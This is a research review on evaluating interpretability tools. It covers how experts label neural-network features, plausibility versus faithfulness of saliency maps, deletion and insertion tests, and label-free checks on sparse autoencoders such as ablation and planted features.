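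Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions biased the experts. Higher agreement with GPT-4 doesn't prove this, because a suggestion can also remind people of something they overlooked. For example, in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study that labelled speakers' personal attributes from their remarks, a language model identified "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker is vegetarian, which annotators had missed. To separate reminders from bias, researchers would need an independent way to check the labels that changed.

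Annotators in that study recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's output, much as the DECODE researchers recommend for features. This order preserves the unassisted label and lets the researchers examine every change of mind. They would still need to treat the revised labels with care, since people can be persuaded at that stage too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) compared people's plausibility ratings for an answer before and after they read a language model's argument about it, and found that the arguments swayed them.

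### Eliciting judgement without a fixed list

Psychologists and risk analysts have long had methods to draw out what experts know without giving them a list of answers. They developed these methods for other purposes, so we can only infer how well they would work on the features of a neural network.

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955 to study how people see those around them. An interviewer presents three items and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. The answer becomes a scale with two ends, such as "hazy" and "sharp". The person then rates all the other items on that scale, and the interviewer moves on to another three.

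For a feature in a mammogram network, researchers could show a radiologist two image patches that activate it and one that does not. If the radiologist pairs the two active patches and calls them hazy, the researchers could then ask the radiologist to rate, say, 50 more patches from hazy to sharp and check whether the ratings follow the feature's activity. Because the radiologist supplies the scale, this can reveal a concept missing from the label set. Guessing gives the right pair a third of the time, so a radiologist who keeps finding it can see a difference between active and inactive patches, even if they can't explain it.

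In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they work. Choi and colleagues used this method with experts who were working with GPT-4's topics. The experts at first objected that the labels were too general, then grew more comfortable with them as the work went on. The finished labels would not have revealed this change. If annotators thought aloud while labeling features, a recording could show that one of them considered an odd pattern and dropped it because it had no name. Like any verbal report, it would still miss causes that the annotator didn't notice.

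John Flanagan described the critical-incident technique in 1954, after using it to study pilots. The interviewer asks experts about a particular event in which someone's action made a difference, rather than asking for general rules. Gary Klein and colleagues later developed a version for skilled decisions, in which the interviewer goes through a difficult case several times and asks what the expert noticed at each point. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it in 1993 with nurses who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before tests confirmed it. The nurses described signs that were missing from the medical literature of the time.

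Interviews like these would be most useful before labelling starts, when they can add to the label set. Radiologists could describe scans that had worried them for reasons they struggled to put in a report, and researchers could then look for features that are active on those scans. This can recover knowledge that experts have but seldom write down, though not patterns that no expert has ever responded to.

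Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. If one of five pathologists describes a feature as "tumour touching fat", the other four can go back to the images and look for it without knowing who suggested it.

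Experts may drift towards the majority view just because it is the majority view. The IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") reduces the pressure to agree. Experts make private estimates, discuss their differences, then make new private estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically, so nobody has to reach a consensus. To use IDEA on features, researchers would turn descriptions into questions with numerical answers, such as "On what share of images with this pattern will the feature fire?" Whichever method they use, they should keep the estimates from before the discussion, since one expert's early answer may be the only sign of an unfamiliar concept.

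The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the researchers know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over 20 questions, about one true answer should fall in a well-calibrated expert's lowest range, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

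To measure calibration, let p₁ to p₄ be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occurred, and N the number of questions:

discrepancy = 2N × sum over the four ranges of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a discrepancy at least this large by chance. If the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1, the discrepancy is 0 and the score is 1. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might get 5, 5, 5 and 5. The discrepancy is then about 20.4 and the score about 0.0001. Experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower, and then:

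weight = calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below a chosen cut-off

Weighting annotators by their accuracy on test questions suits features unusually well, because every new image can test whether an annotator correctly predicts when a feature fires. An annotator who predicts well would count for more than three colleagues who agree with each other but predict badly, whereas a majority vote would favor the three. However, someone who predicts calcification features perfectly may be no better than anyone else at spotting a concept that medicine has no name for. The test questions would have to include some features that follow unfamiliar rules, or the weights would mostly reflect familiarity with known concepts.

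### Finding the odd one out

When people judge a feature through a written description, their score depends partly on who wrote the description. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read a description and choose which of two similar texts would activate the feature. Guessing would average 25 correct answers out of 50. The annotators averaged 31 with the default descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and 43.67 with descriptions from a model the researchers had trained to write them. Researchers who used only the default descriptions could easily have attributed the low score to the features themselves.

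Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave judges no description of the feature. Judges saw five short texts, four of which activated the same feature about equally strongly, and had to pick out the intruder that did not activate it. Highlighting marked the words that activated the feature in the four matching texts, and random words in the intruder. Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature is interpretable if someone can grasp its meaning intuitively and tell which texts activate it, even if the meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase.

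Two researchers tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model, acting as the judges themselves. On average, they found the intruder, the example that didn't belong, 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The average is probably higher than newcomers would achieve, because both judges had long experience of such features and may have become familiar with individual ones during the test, though they shuffled the order to limit this.

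In the same test, accuracy rose to 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activity, so a study that showed only the strongest examples would make the same features look clearer. A feature's meaning may also change with the strength of its activity. Given four of a feature's strongest examples and one of its weakest, Llama picked out the weak one 51% of the time. For features like these, a description based on the strongest examples would leave out part of what the feature responds to.

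Paulo and Belrose gave the same test to several language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's feature scores correlated closely with the human scores (0.85) but were mostly lower. Paulo and Belrose saw this as good news because it suggests that language models are not finding convoluted patterns that people miss.

This is real evidence against the worry that automated scoring rewards features only a machine can understand. It is weaker evidence that such features don't exist. The human judges saw only 10 to 20 tests per feature on average, so each score is uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points, which could hide a few features that the model understood better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a stronger model might do better on the features that neither it nor the judges understood. Those features could be noise, or they could follow rules that the judges and the model couldn't work out from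 five snippets.

Intruder detection suits concepts that people can perceive but have no word for. It misses concepts that people would have to learn first, unless the judges get feedback and enough practice to learn them.

### A panel of experts from several fields

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) asked experts open questions about patterns that a machine had picked out. They trained networks on eight tasks, such as predicting low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye or smoking status from an image of the retina. They then trained an image generator to redraw the pictures while preserving each network's predictions. By adjusting one generator setting at a time, they could change a single attribute of an image and see how the prediction changed. They searched 3,904 settings and kept about ten for each network.

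The panel included doctors, social scientists and machine learning engineers. For each attribute, they saw five animated images in which it grew stronger and weaker. A clinical specialist described the change first, and the social scientists, who could see the specialist's notes, then added their comments. Each panelist then reviewed all the notes alone and searched the literature in their own field before the group met to discuss what the attribute might mean. The panel recorded rival explanations when more than one seemed plausible, rather than forcing a consensus.

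The attributes fell into three broad groups. Some were known signs, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart chamber. Others were probably confounded, meaning they predict the condition only through some third factor. For example, thicker eyeliner made the network more likely to predict low haemoglobin, presumably because women wear more eyeliner and more often have low haemoglobin. A few were possibly new. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, and the panel suggested this might reflect changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more often diseased in people with diabetes.

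A panel drawn from several fields helped with this sorting. The engineers described the eyeliner attribute as "eye makeup", a doctor recognised the link with sex, and the wider panel noticed that only black eyeliner was changing and asked whether the result would hold for darker skin. An ophthalmologist working alone might have recognised the link with sex but missed the later points.

Experts can also readily explain a pattern that isn't there. The medical experts saw a pale ring around the cornea grow thicker, without knowing which way the prediction moved. They reasoned that the ring comes with age and that older patients would probably have worse blood sugar, but a thicker ring made the network predict better control. The panel eventually suspected that the cause was how the data had been collected. The screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who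 remained were healthier than average. Had the experts seen only the attribute, their first explanation would have been recorded as a known medical sign. Asking annotators to predict the direction before they see it is an easy test that other protocols could copy.

"Possibly new" here means the panel found no established explanation. Nobody had yet tested whether pale eyelid margins indicate high blood sugar in other patients. The network behind that finding was also fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.70, while Lang and colleagues had aimed for about 0.8 or above.

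The panel didn't have time to discuss every attribute, so one expert in each field chose which to include, favouring those that were easy to see and looked physiologically plausible. This is a reasonable way to save time, but plausibility depends on existing medical knowledge, so the strangest attributes were the most likely to be dropped. Lang and colleagues also report changes that experts could see clearly in the animations but could not describe or explain. A protocol that accepts only named concepts could not record these changes.

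## Matching human reasons and matching the model's reasons

Even with an ideal annotation protocol, labels record how people reach an answer, and a network may reach the same answer differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to stop confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which researchers usually measure by how well it matches the reasons people would give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes.

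A network trained to diagnose melanoma from photographs of skin lesions might learn to look for a watermark if most of the melanoma photographs came from one clinic that stamped them with it. A saliency map that highlights the watermark would then be faithful but implausible, and it would score zero against dermatologists' outlines of the lesions. A map that highlights the lesion could get a perfect score because it is plausible, even though it is unfaithful.

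Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because nobody has a correct account of the model to check an explanation against. They also rule out using human labels for the correct answer, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Measuring whether an explanation improves people's decisions also doesn't show whether it matches the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

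### The argument for scoring by human marks

Researchers who score explanations against human marks seldom spell out why this should reveal what a model computes. The argument would have to be something like this:

1. People marked the evidence that supports the right answer.
2. An accurate model uses the same evidence.
3. So a correct explanation of an accurate model matches the marks.

In the watermark example, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. The network could still be very accurate on new photographs from the same clinics.

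Premise 2 resembles an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the dermatologists count as one of the models, this assumption implies that a network that always agrees with them reasons as they do. That inference is more believable when the test images are more varied. On photographs without watermarks, for instance, the network and the dermatologists would soon disagree. But if two cues always occur together, we can't tell from their agreement which cue the network uses.

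Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a review calls a film "dreadful" and "a waste of two hours". A person might mark only "dreadful" as evidence that the review is negative, while a network relies on "a waste of two hours", which is equally good evidence. The conclusion follows only if the marks include all the evidence that a sensible model might use.

### Deleting words to test an explanation

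DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They scored explanations for plausibility by comparing them with these marks. To score faithfulness, they deleted words and observed how the model's output changed. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer on text x, and let r be the words the explanation picks out:

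comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a review being positive. The probability falls to 55% without the highlighted words and to 90% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.40 (0.95 − 0.55), and a high value means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is 0.05 (0.95 − 0.90), where lower is better because it means the words were nearly enough by themselves. For saliency maps, which score every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeated the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results.

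They compared several kinds of map, including LIME and one based on attention, the weights a network gives to different words when it combines them. The table shows the five datasets on which they used BERT, a language model from Google. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when the words people marked get higher scores.

| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random |
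|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

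On all five datasets, LIME scores higher than attention on comprehensiveness, which is measured by deleting words. But attention agrees better with the human marks on three of them, including film reviews, so a researcher's choice between the two methods there would depend on which measure they trusted. LIME has an advantage in the deletion test because it also works by deleting words.

On the other two datasets, attention scores far higher than LIME for agreement with people, possibly because of how the score is calculated. For reports of medical trials, attention got 0.506 and LIME got 0.014. Random scores also got 0.014, roughly the share of words that people had marked. Under one common way of calculating the area, a map that gave every word the same score would get (1 + 0.014)/2, or 0.507, which is almost the same as attention's result.

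### Applying the same tests to human marks

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the marks themselves, which researchers call rationales. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, then a standard language model. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score and 0 the worst.

Human marks often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets the marks were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. This counts somewhat against premise 2, because if it were true, we would expect human evidence to suit the more accurate model.

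Annotators' mistakes caused some of the low scores. To check a claim about when the album *No Way Out* was released, they marked text that did not include the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a comment with two personal attacks, they marked only the first. One attack was enough to produce the model's prediction, so removing the marked one changed almost nothing, and comprehensiveness was 0.001.

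In another case the marks look fine. In one sentence a man "sits" on a couch, in the other he is "laying" on it, and the annotators marked these two words. Sufficiency was only 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that the words conflict. A low score can therefore come from the marks or from the model, and it counts against premise 1 only when it comes from the marks.

Accuracy is a better test of premise 1 because it is measured against the right answer rather than the model's prediction. Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the marked text, with and without retraining it on such text. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the ordinary model with the full text. The text people mark therefore often contains enough evidence for the right answer, though it worked badly for short film-review snippets and personal attacks. But a model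 that reads the whole text may still use something else.

Carton and colleagues also found a flaw in the measures. When a comment contains no personal attack, annotators have nothing to mark. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so in one example an empty set of marks got a sufficiency of 0.971. They therefore compared each score S with S₀, the sufficiency of an empty text:

normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

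Suppose the model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.98 for the full comment, 0.94 for the marked words and 0.90 for an empty text. S is then 0.96 and S₀ is 0.92, so the correction lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.50. After this correction, the marks for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

The scores also kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had levelled off, so the same human marks could score better or worse on two equally accurate versions of one model.

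### What is wrong with deletion tests

Researchers still use sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but more cautiously. Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recommends treating them as specific diagnostic tests and considering other properties too. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model has seen, or remove context it needs to understand the rest. Some newer versions alter the numbers that represent a word instead of deleting it, which makes the input less unnatural. Sun also found that highlighted words could score well on faithfulness and still be a poor guide to whether a model had used a document it was given.

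Deleting pixels from an image also requires choosing what to replace them with. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 kinds of saliency map on a standard image classifier. In the deletion test, they first replaced the pixels that each map rated most important and measured how fast the classifier's output fell. The ranking of the maps changed greatly depending on whether they used zeros, averages, noise or something else.

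They proved that this happens even in a very simple model. For example, a model might compute x₁ + 3x₂ for an image with two pixels, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first pixel seems more important. But if we add a little noise to each pixel instead, the second affects the output three times as much. A map that multiplies each pixel's value by its weight is best under the zero test, while a map that shows only the weights is best under the noise test. Both maps are right about the model, but they measure different things.

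The reverse test, insertion, starts with a blank or scrambled image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike natural ones. Picard and colleagues found that replacements that removed more information tended to make images less natural. They designed a replacement that better balances removing information with keeping images natural, using an image that activates almost nothing in one of the network's last layers.

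Researchers sometimes judge a faithfulness test by whether its results look right to them. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test on chest X-rays that keeps only the most highlighted parts of each image and records the network's output. A random mask scored 0.683, while Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces smooth patches of colour, scored 0.594. The researchers had found the Grad-CAM maps more focused and easier to explain, so they advised caution with the test. They may be right, since it is odd for Grad-CAM to score below a random mask. But the maps could also look convincing and still be poor guides to the network, a problem that faithfulness tests are meant to detect.

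Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail some such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is, perhaps separately for each task or type of input, so that researchers could say when it is faithful enough to use. For example, a map might be reliable for large lesions but useless for small ones.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

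Premise 2 is hard to test directly, as a large study of chest X-rays shows. In the preprint of *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (final version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven kinds of saliency map on networks that detect ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to measure how closely experts' outlines match.

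Saporta and colleagues measured the overlap between the map and the reference outline, as a share of their combined area, and the map's hit rate in the pointing game. They scored only images on which the network had correctly detected the condition. Grad-CAM was the best method overall. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, but for consolidation Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

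Harvard Medical School announced the study under the headline *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, which treats the gap as a failing of the heatmaps. Saporta and colleagues were more careful, and said that it is hard to know whether the model or the saliency method is responsible. A low score can have at least three causes:

- The map is bad, and the network does use the region that radiologists outlined.
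- The network is bad, and has not learned to recognise the condition properly.
- The map and the network are both good, but the network uses other evidence.

Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, illustrate the difficulty. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's highest point fell inside the outline only 35.7% of the time. Poor detection probably doesn't explain this mismatch, at least on these images. The map may be too coarse to trace a thin tube. Or the network may have learned to identify patients with devices by other signs of illness, since these patients tend to be very ill.

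Other results support the first cause. Grad-CAM did worse on small and irregular shapes, and a radiologist who helped inspect the maps found that they were coarse and often crossed clear anatomical boundaries. But a network may also rely more on the surroundings when a finding is small, so these results aren't conclusive. The maps also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, so the quality of the network probably has some effect on the match.

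Researchers could separate the causes further by hiding the outlined region in one copy of each X-ray and the highlighted region in another. If only hiding the outlined region changes the prediction, the map is wrong. If only hiding the highlighted region changes it, the network uses evidence outside the outline. As in other deletion tests, the blank patch may itself affect the prediction. The answer is clearer when researchers plant the evidence themselves, because they then know what the network has to use.

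A high score is also ambiguous. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a heatmap can look convincing when the network uses the wrong region and the map fails to show it. The watermark example has both errors, and its unfaithful map would persuade dermatologists that the network was working properly.

### Should researchers aim for plausibility?

In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that optimising explanations for plausibility is sometimes harmful and never makes a model more transparent. If researchers train an explanation method to match human marks, it can learn to highlight lesions whatever the network does. Users will assume the highlights show what the network used, and may accept a wrong diagnosis because the explanation looks convincing.

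If explanations must stay faithful, training them to match people's reasons would change the network itself. A faithful explanation can match people's reasons only if the network uses those reasons, which may make it less accurate. If the network had been using a valid but unfamiliar concept, this training would tend to remove it.

Jin and colleagues' other main objection concerns trust. People expect good reasons to go with right answers, so an explanation that always looks good doesn't help them spot mistakes. Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 cases. Map A overlaps with the human marks by 0.9 in every case. Map B overlaps by 0.8 when the network is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. Map A has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.68, but only map B can help a doctor notice when the network may be wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest scoring explanations by how closely their plausibility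 tracks the quality of the model's decisions.

By itself, this score would reward Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose highlights look sensible when the model is right and silly when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues avoid this by also requiring faithfulness, but their score still penalizes explanations that show unfamiliar concepts. If a network made correct diagnoses from a sign doctors don't know, a faithful map of it would get a poor score because it would look implausible to them even when the diagnosis was correct.

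Defenders of plausibility can reply that explanations are meant for people, and that an explanation nobody can follow is of little use. Jin and colleagues' own research with neurosurgeons supports this. The surgeons preferred heatmaps that missed some important regions to heatmaps that highlighted unexpected ones, which they found confusing.

Jin and colleagues answer that the form of an explanation should suit people, but its content need not match what they already believe. A heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network relied on, so doctors have to supply the rest of the reasoning. An explanation that also described what was unusual about the highlighted tissue would be easier to follow, even if doctors didn't expect that region to matter. This is a good answer when somebody can write the description, but there may not yet be words for an unfamiliar concept.

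A more persuasive defence is that comparing explanations with human marks helps people find shortcuts. In the watermark example, the mismatch between the highlighted region and the lesion would alert the dermatologists, who wouldn't need to understand anything new about skin to see the problem. But the comparison works only if the map is faithful, because a map trained to match the outlines would hide the watermark. Researchers should therefore first test faithfulness separately, then use the human marks to decide which cases to look at.

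### Treating a mismatch as something to investigate

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) built a tool for this purpose, called *Shared Interest*. It compares the region that a saliency map highlights with the region that people marked, using precision, recall and the share of their combined area that the two have in common. The tool then sorts each example by how the regions overlap and by whether the model was right, which gives eight patterns:

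| How the regions overlap | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They are nearly the same | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Highlights cover only part of the marked region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Highlights cover the marked region and more | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| They barely overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

An ordinary overlap score would rate a "sufficient context" case and a "distractor" similarly, but they need different follow-up. In one "sufficient context" example, the model recognised a snowmobile by a helmet, so a researcher might check whether it can still recognise snowmobiles when no helmet is visible. In a "distractor", the model classified a picture labelled "moped" as "church" because of a church in the background. That is arguably a problem with the label, since the picture shows both.

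Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes using this tool with a dermatologist to examine a melanoma network. In many "sufficient context" images, the network had classified a lesion as benign because of artefacts elsewhere in the picture. These artefacts appeared only in the dataset's benign images, which made them a real-life version of the watermark. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

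The dermatologist reacted differently to the "context dependent" images, where the network seemed to use the lesion and some of the skin around it. An overlap score would penalize the map for including the extra skin, but the dermatologist knew that cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion, and wondered whether the network was detecting subtle changes that doctors miss. Nobody tested this, and the network may equally have picked up something irrelevant about the skin, or LIME, which produced the maps, may have highlighted the skin by mistake.

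Mismatches can also expose faults in the labels. A researcher who had previously studied explanations of beer reviews used the tool to look at reviews where the highlights and the human marks didn't overlap. Some of the human marks were incomplete or incorrect, which the researcher had never noticed when skimming the same data in a long unsorted file.

The tool takes the saliency map as given, and Boggust and colleagues treat its faithfulness as a separate question. They also write that every example would ideally be "human aligned". That is a reasonable aim for a network that recognises snowmobiles, but in melanoma diagnosis it would mean giving up any cue in the surrounding skin that dermatologists do not yet know.

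## Tests that do not depend on human labels

A tool may score low against expert labels because its features represent unfamiliar concepts or because they are meaningless. If an SAE produces 10,000 features and 8,000 of them match nothing people recognise, its developers can claim that the model has 8,000 concepts people lack. Expert labels can't disprove this, because the claim is that experts have no labels for those concepts. Human labels have many faults, but a tool can fail a test based on them. A test that doesn't use them needs other evidence that could count against a feature before anyone can name it.

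Researchers can test a feature without human labels by changing it and observing how the model responds, planting a cue whose role they already know, comparing the feature with random ones, or checking whether it appears in another training run.

### Changing the feature

If a network uses a feature, removing or amplifying it should change the output. This test needs no name, because researchers can state their prediction in terms of the feature's own activity. Suppose they set a feature to zero on half of their X-rays, and the predicted chance of pneumonia falls by about 0.1 for each unit of activity removed. They write this rule down and check it on the other half. Removing a random pattern of activity also has some effect, so they repeat the procedure with, say, 1,000 random patterns of the same size. The result supports the feature only if its effect is larger and more regular than nearly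 all of theirs. (TAPAScore, the test with edited images from Klotz and colleagues, also makes an intervention, but only for features that already match a label.)

An early study of this kind had a surprising result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed single units from image classifiers and measured how much worse the networks became. They also measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

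selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

A unit's selectivity score compares its average activity for the class that activates it most with its average for all the other classes. A unit that fires only for cats scores 1. People find highly selective units the easiest to interpret, but removing them did no more harm to the network than removing others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, removing them did somewhat less harm, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance.

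Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of the damage to the worst-affected class.

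Both studies removed units from finished networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that this can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training, and a follow-up found that less selective networks were more robust to naturally corrupted images. These results mean that a unit's lack of obvious meaning is not evidence that it is unimportant. They don't settle whether this holds for unfamiliar concepts, because the classes were human categories and Morcos and colleagues did not examine selectivity for anything finer.

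More recent work on SAEs has found similar results. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could describe its features and how well amplifying those features steered the text towards the described concepts. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, the correlation disappeared.

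Their steering score can't be used for an unnamed feature, since it rewards text that expresses a described concept. Their measure of confidence can, because it uses only the model's own probabilities:

C = −(1/k) × sum of log p over the k most likely next words

change = C with the feature amplified − C without it

A feature with no effect on the output may still do something earlier in the network. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated features that detect words in the input from features that make the model output particular words, and found that few features in Gemma 2 did both. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". One in layer 22 steered the text towards hair, although "hair" was not among the words that activated it most. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures,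 possibly because they take part in intermediate steps.

Removing a feature may also change nothing because the network holds the same information elsewhere. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference. SAEs can worsen this problem by splitting one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features similar to a concept's direction tend to steer about equally well. Researchers should therefore remove an unnamed feature together with the features most similar to it before concluding that it does nothing.

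The more serious problem is that a meaningless blend can pass the test. If an SAE has mixed a signal for calcification with a signal for the type of scanner, amplifying the mixture will reliably change the output, even though the network has no concept that combines the two. To measure how often a tool produces blends, researchers need a case where they already know which concepts the network uses.

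### Planting a known answer

Making a network use a particular cue is difficult. In one earlier benchmark, the background of each photograph always revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird, so the benchmark's makers expected a correct saliency map to highlight the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a network trained on those photographs could classify them well from the animal alone or from the background alone. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

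In one experiment, researchers labelled photographs of two similar bird species "positive" or "negative" at random, then altered only the positive ones, for example with a watermark or a blur. The species therefore didn't predict the label, so a network that was right on more than 95% of new photographs must have been using the alteration. Researchers can also keep each original label with probability r and switch it otherwise. Without the alteration, a network's expected accuracy then can't exceed r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.

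A correct map should put nearly all its weight on the region that the alteration affects. When that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best of the five methods, put 69% of its weight there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were also often worse at showing that a network had relied on the *absence* of a watermark.

Attention weights did even worse on the same test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. The researchers recommend a "dry run" of this kind before applying a tool to a real model.

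Sometimes the task itself determines what an explanation should highlight. In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) used models that classify whether a passage answers a question. When a model correctly classifies a passage as answering the question, a good explanation should highlight the sentence that contains the answer. As a check, they found that removing that sentence lowered the model's confidence much more than removing all the others. But people had marked where the answers were, and an earlier analysis found that a single sentence was enough to answer only 86.4% of the questions.

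*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial network activity generated from 16,384 planted features, each a random direction. Some features could fire only when a broader one did. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88 for detecting the planted features, while probes trained with the right answers reached 0.97. Because the planted directions have no human meaning, the score can't be biased towards features that people find easy to read.

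Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* when they planted 3,200 features, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. One of them, TopK, recovered 43% of the planted features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Each SAE had room for all 3,200, so many of its features must have been blends, duplicates or something else that nobody planted. Unfamiliar concepts are probably more often rare than common, and the SAEs were worst at recovering rare features.

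Planted features can also reveal when an intervention test measures the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked two popular scores based on removing features. One measures how well the removal rids a classifier of a bias, and the other measures how well it damages one classifier while sparing related ones. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the planted features, but it scored lower on the bias measure than 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. At its standard setting, the other score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the planted ones.

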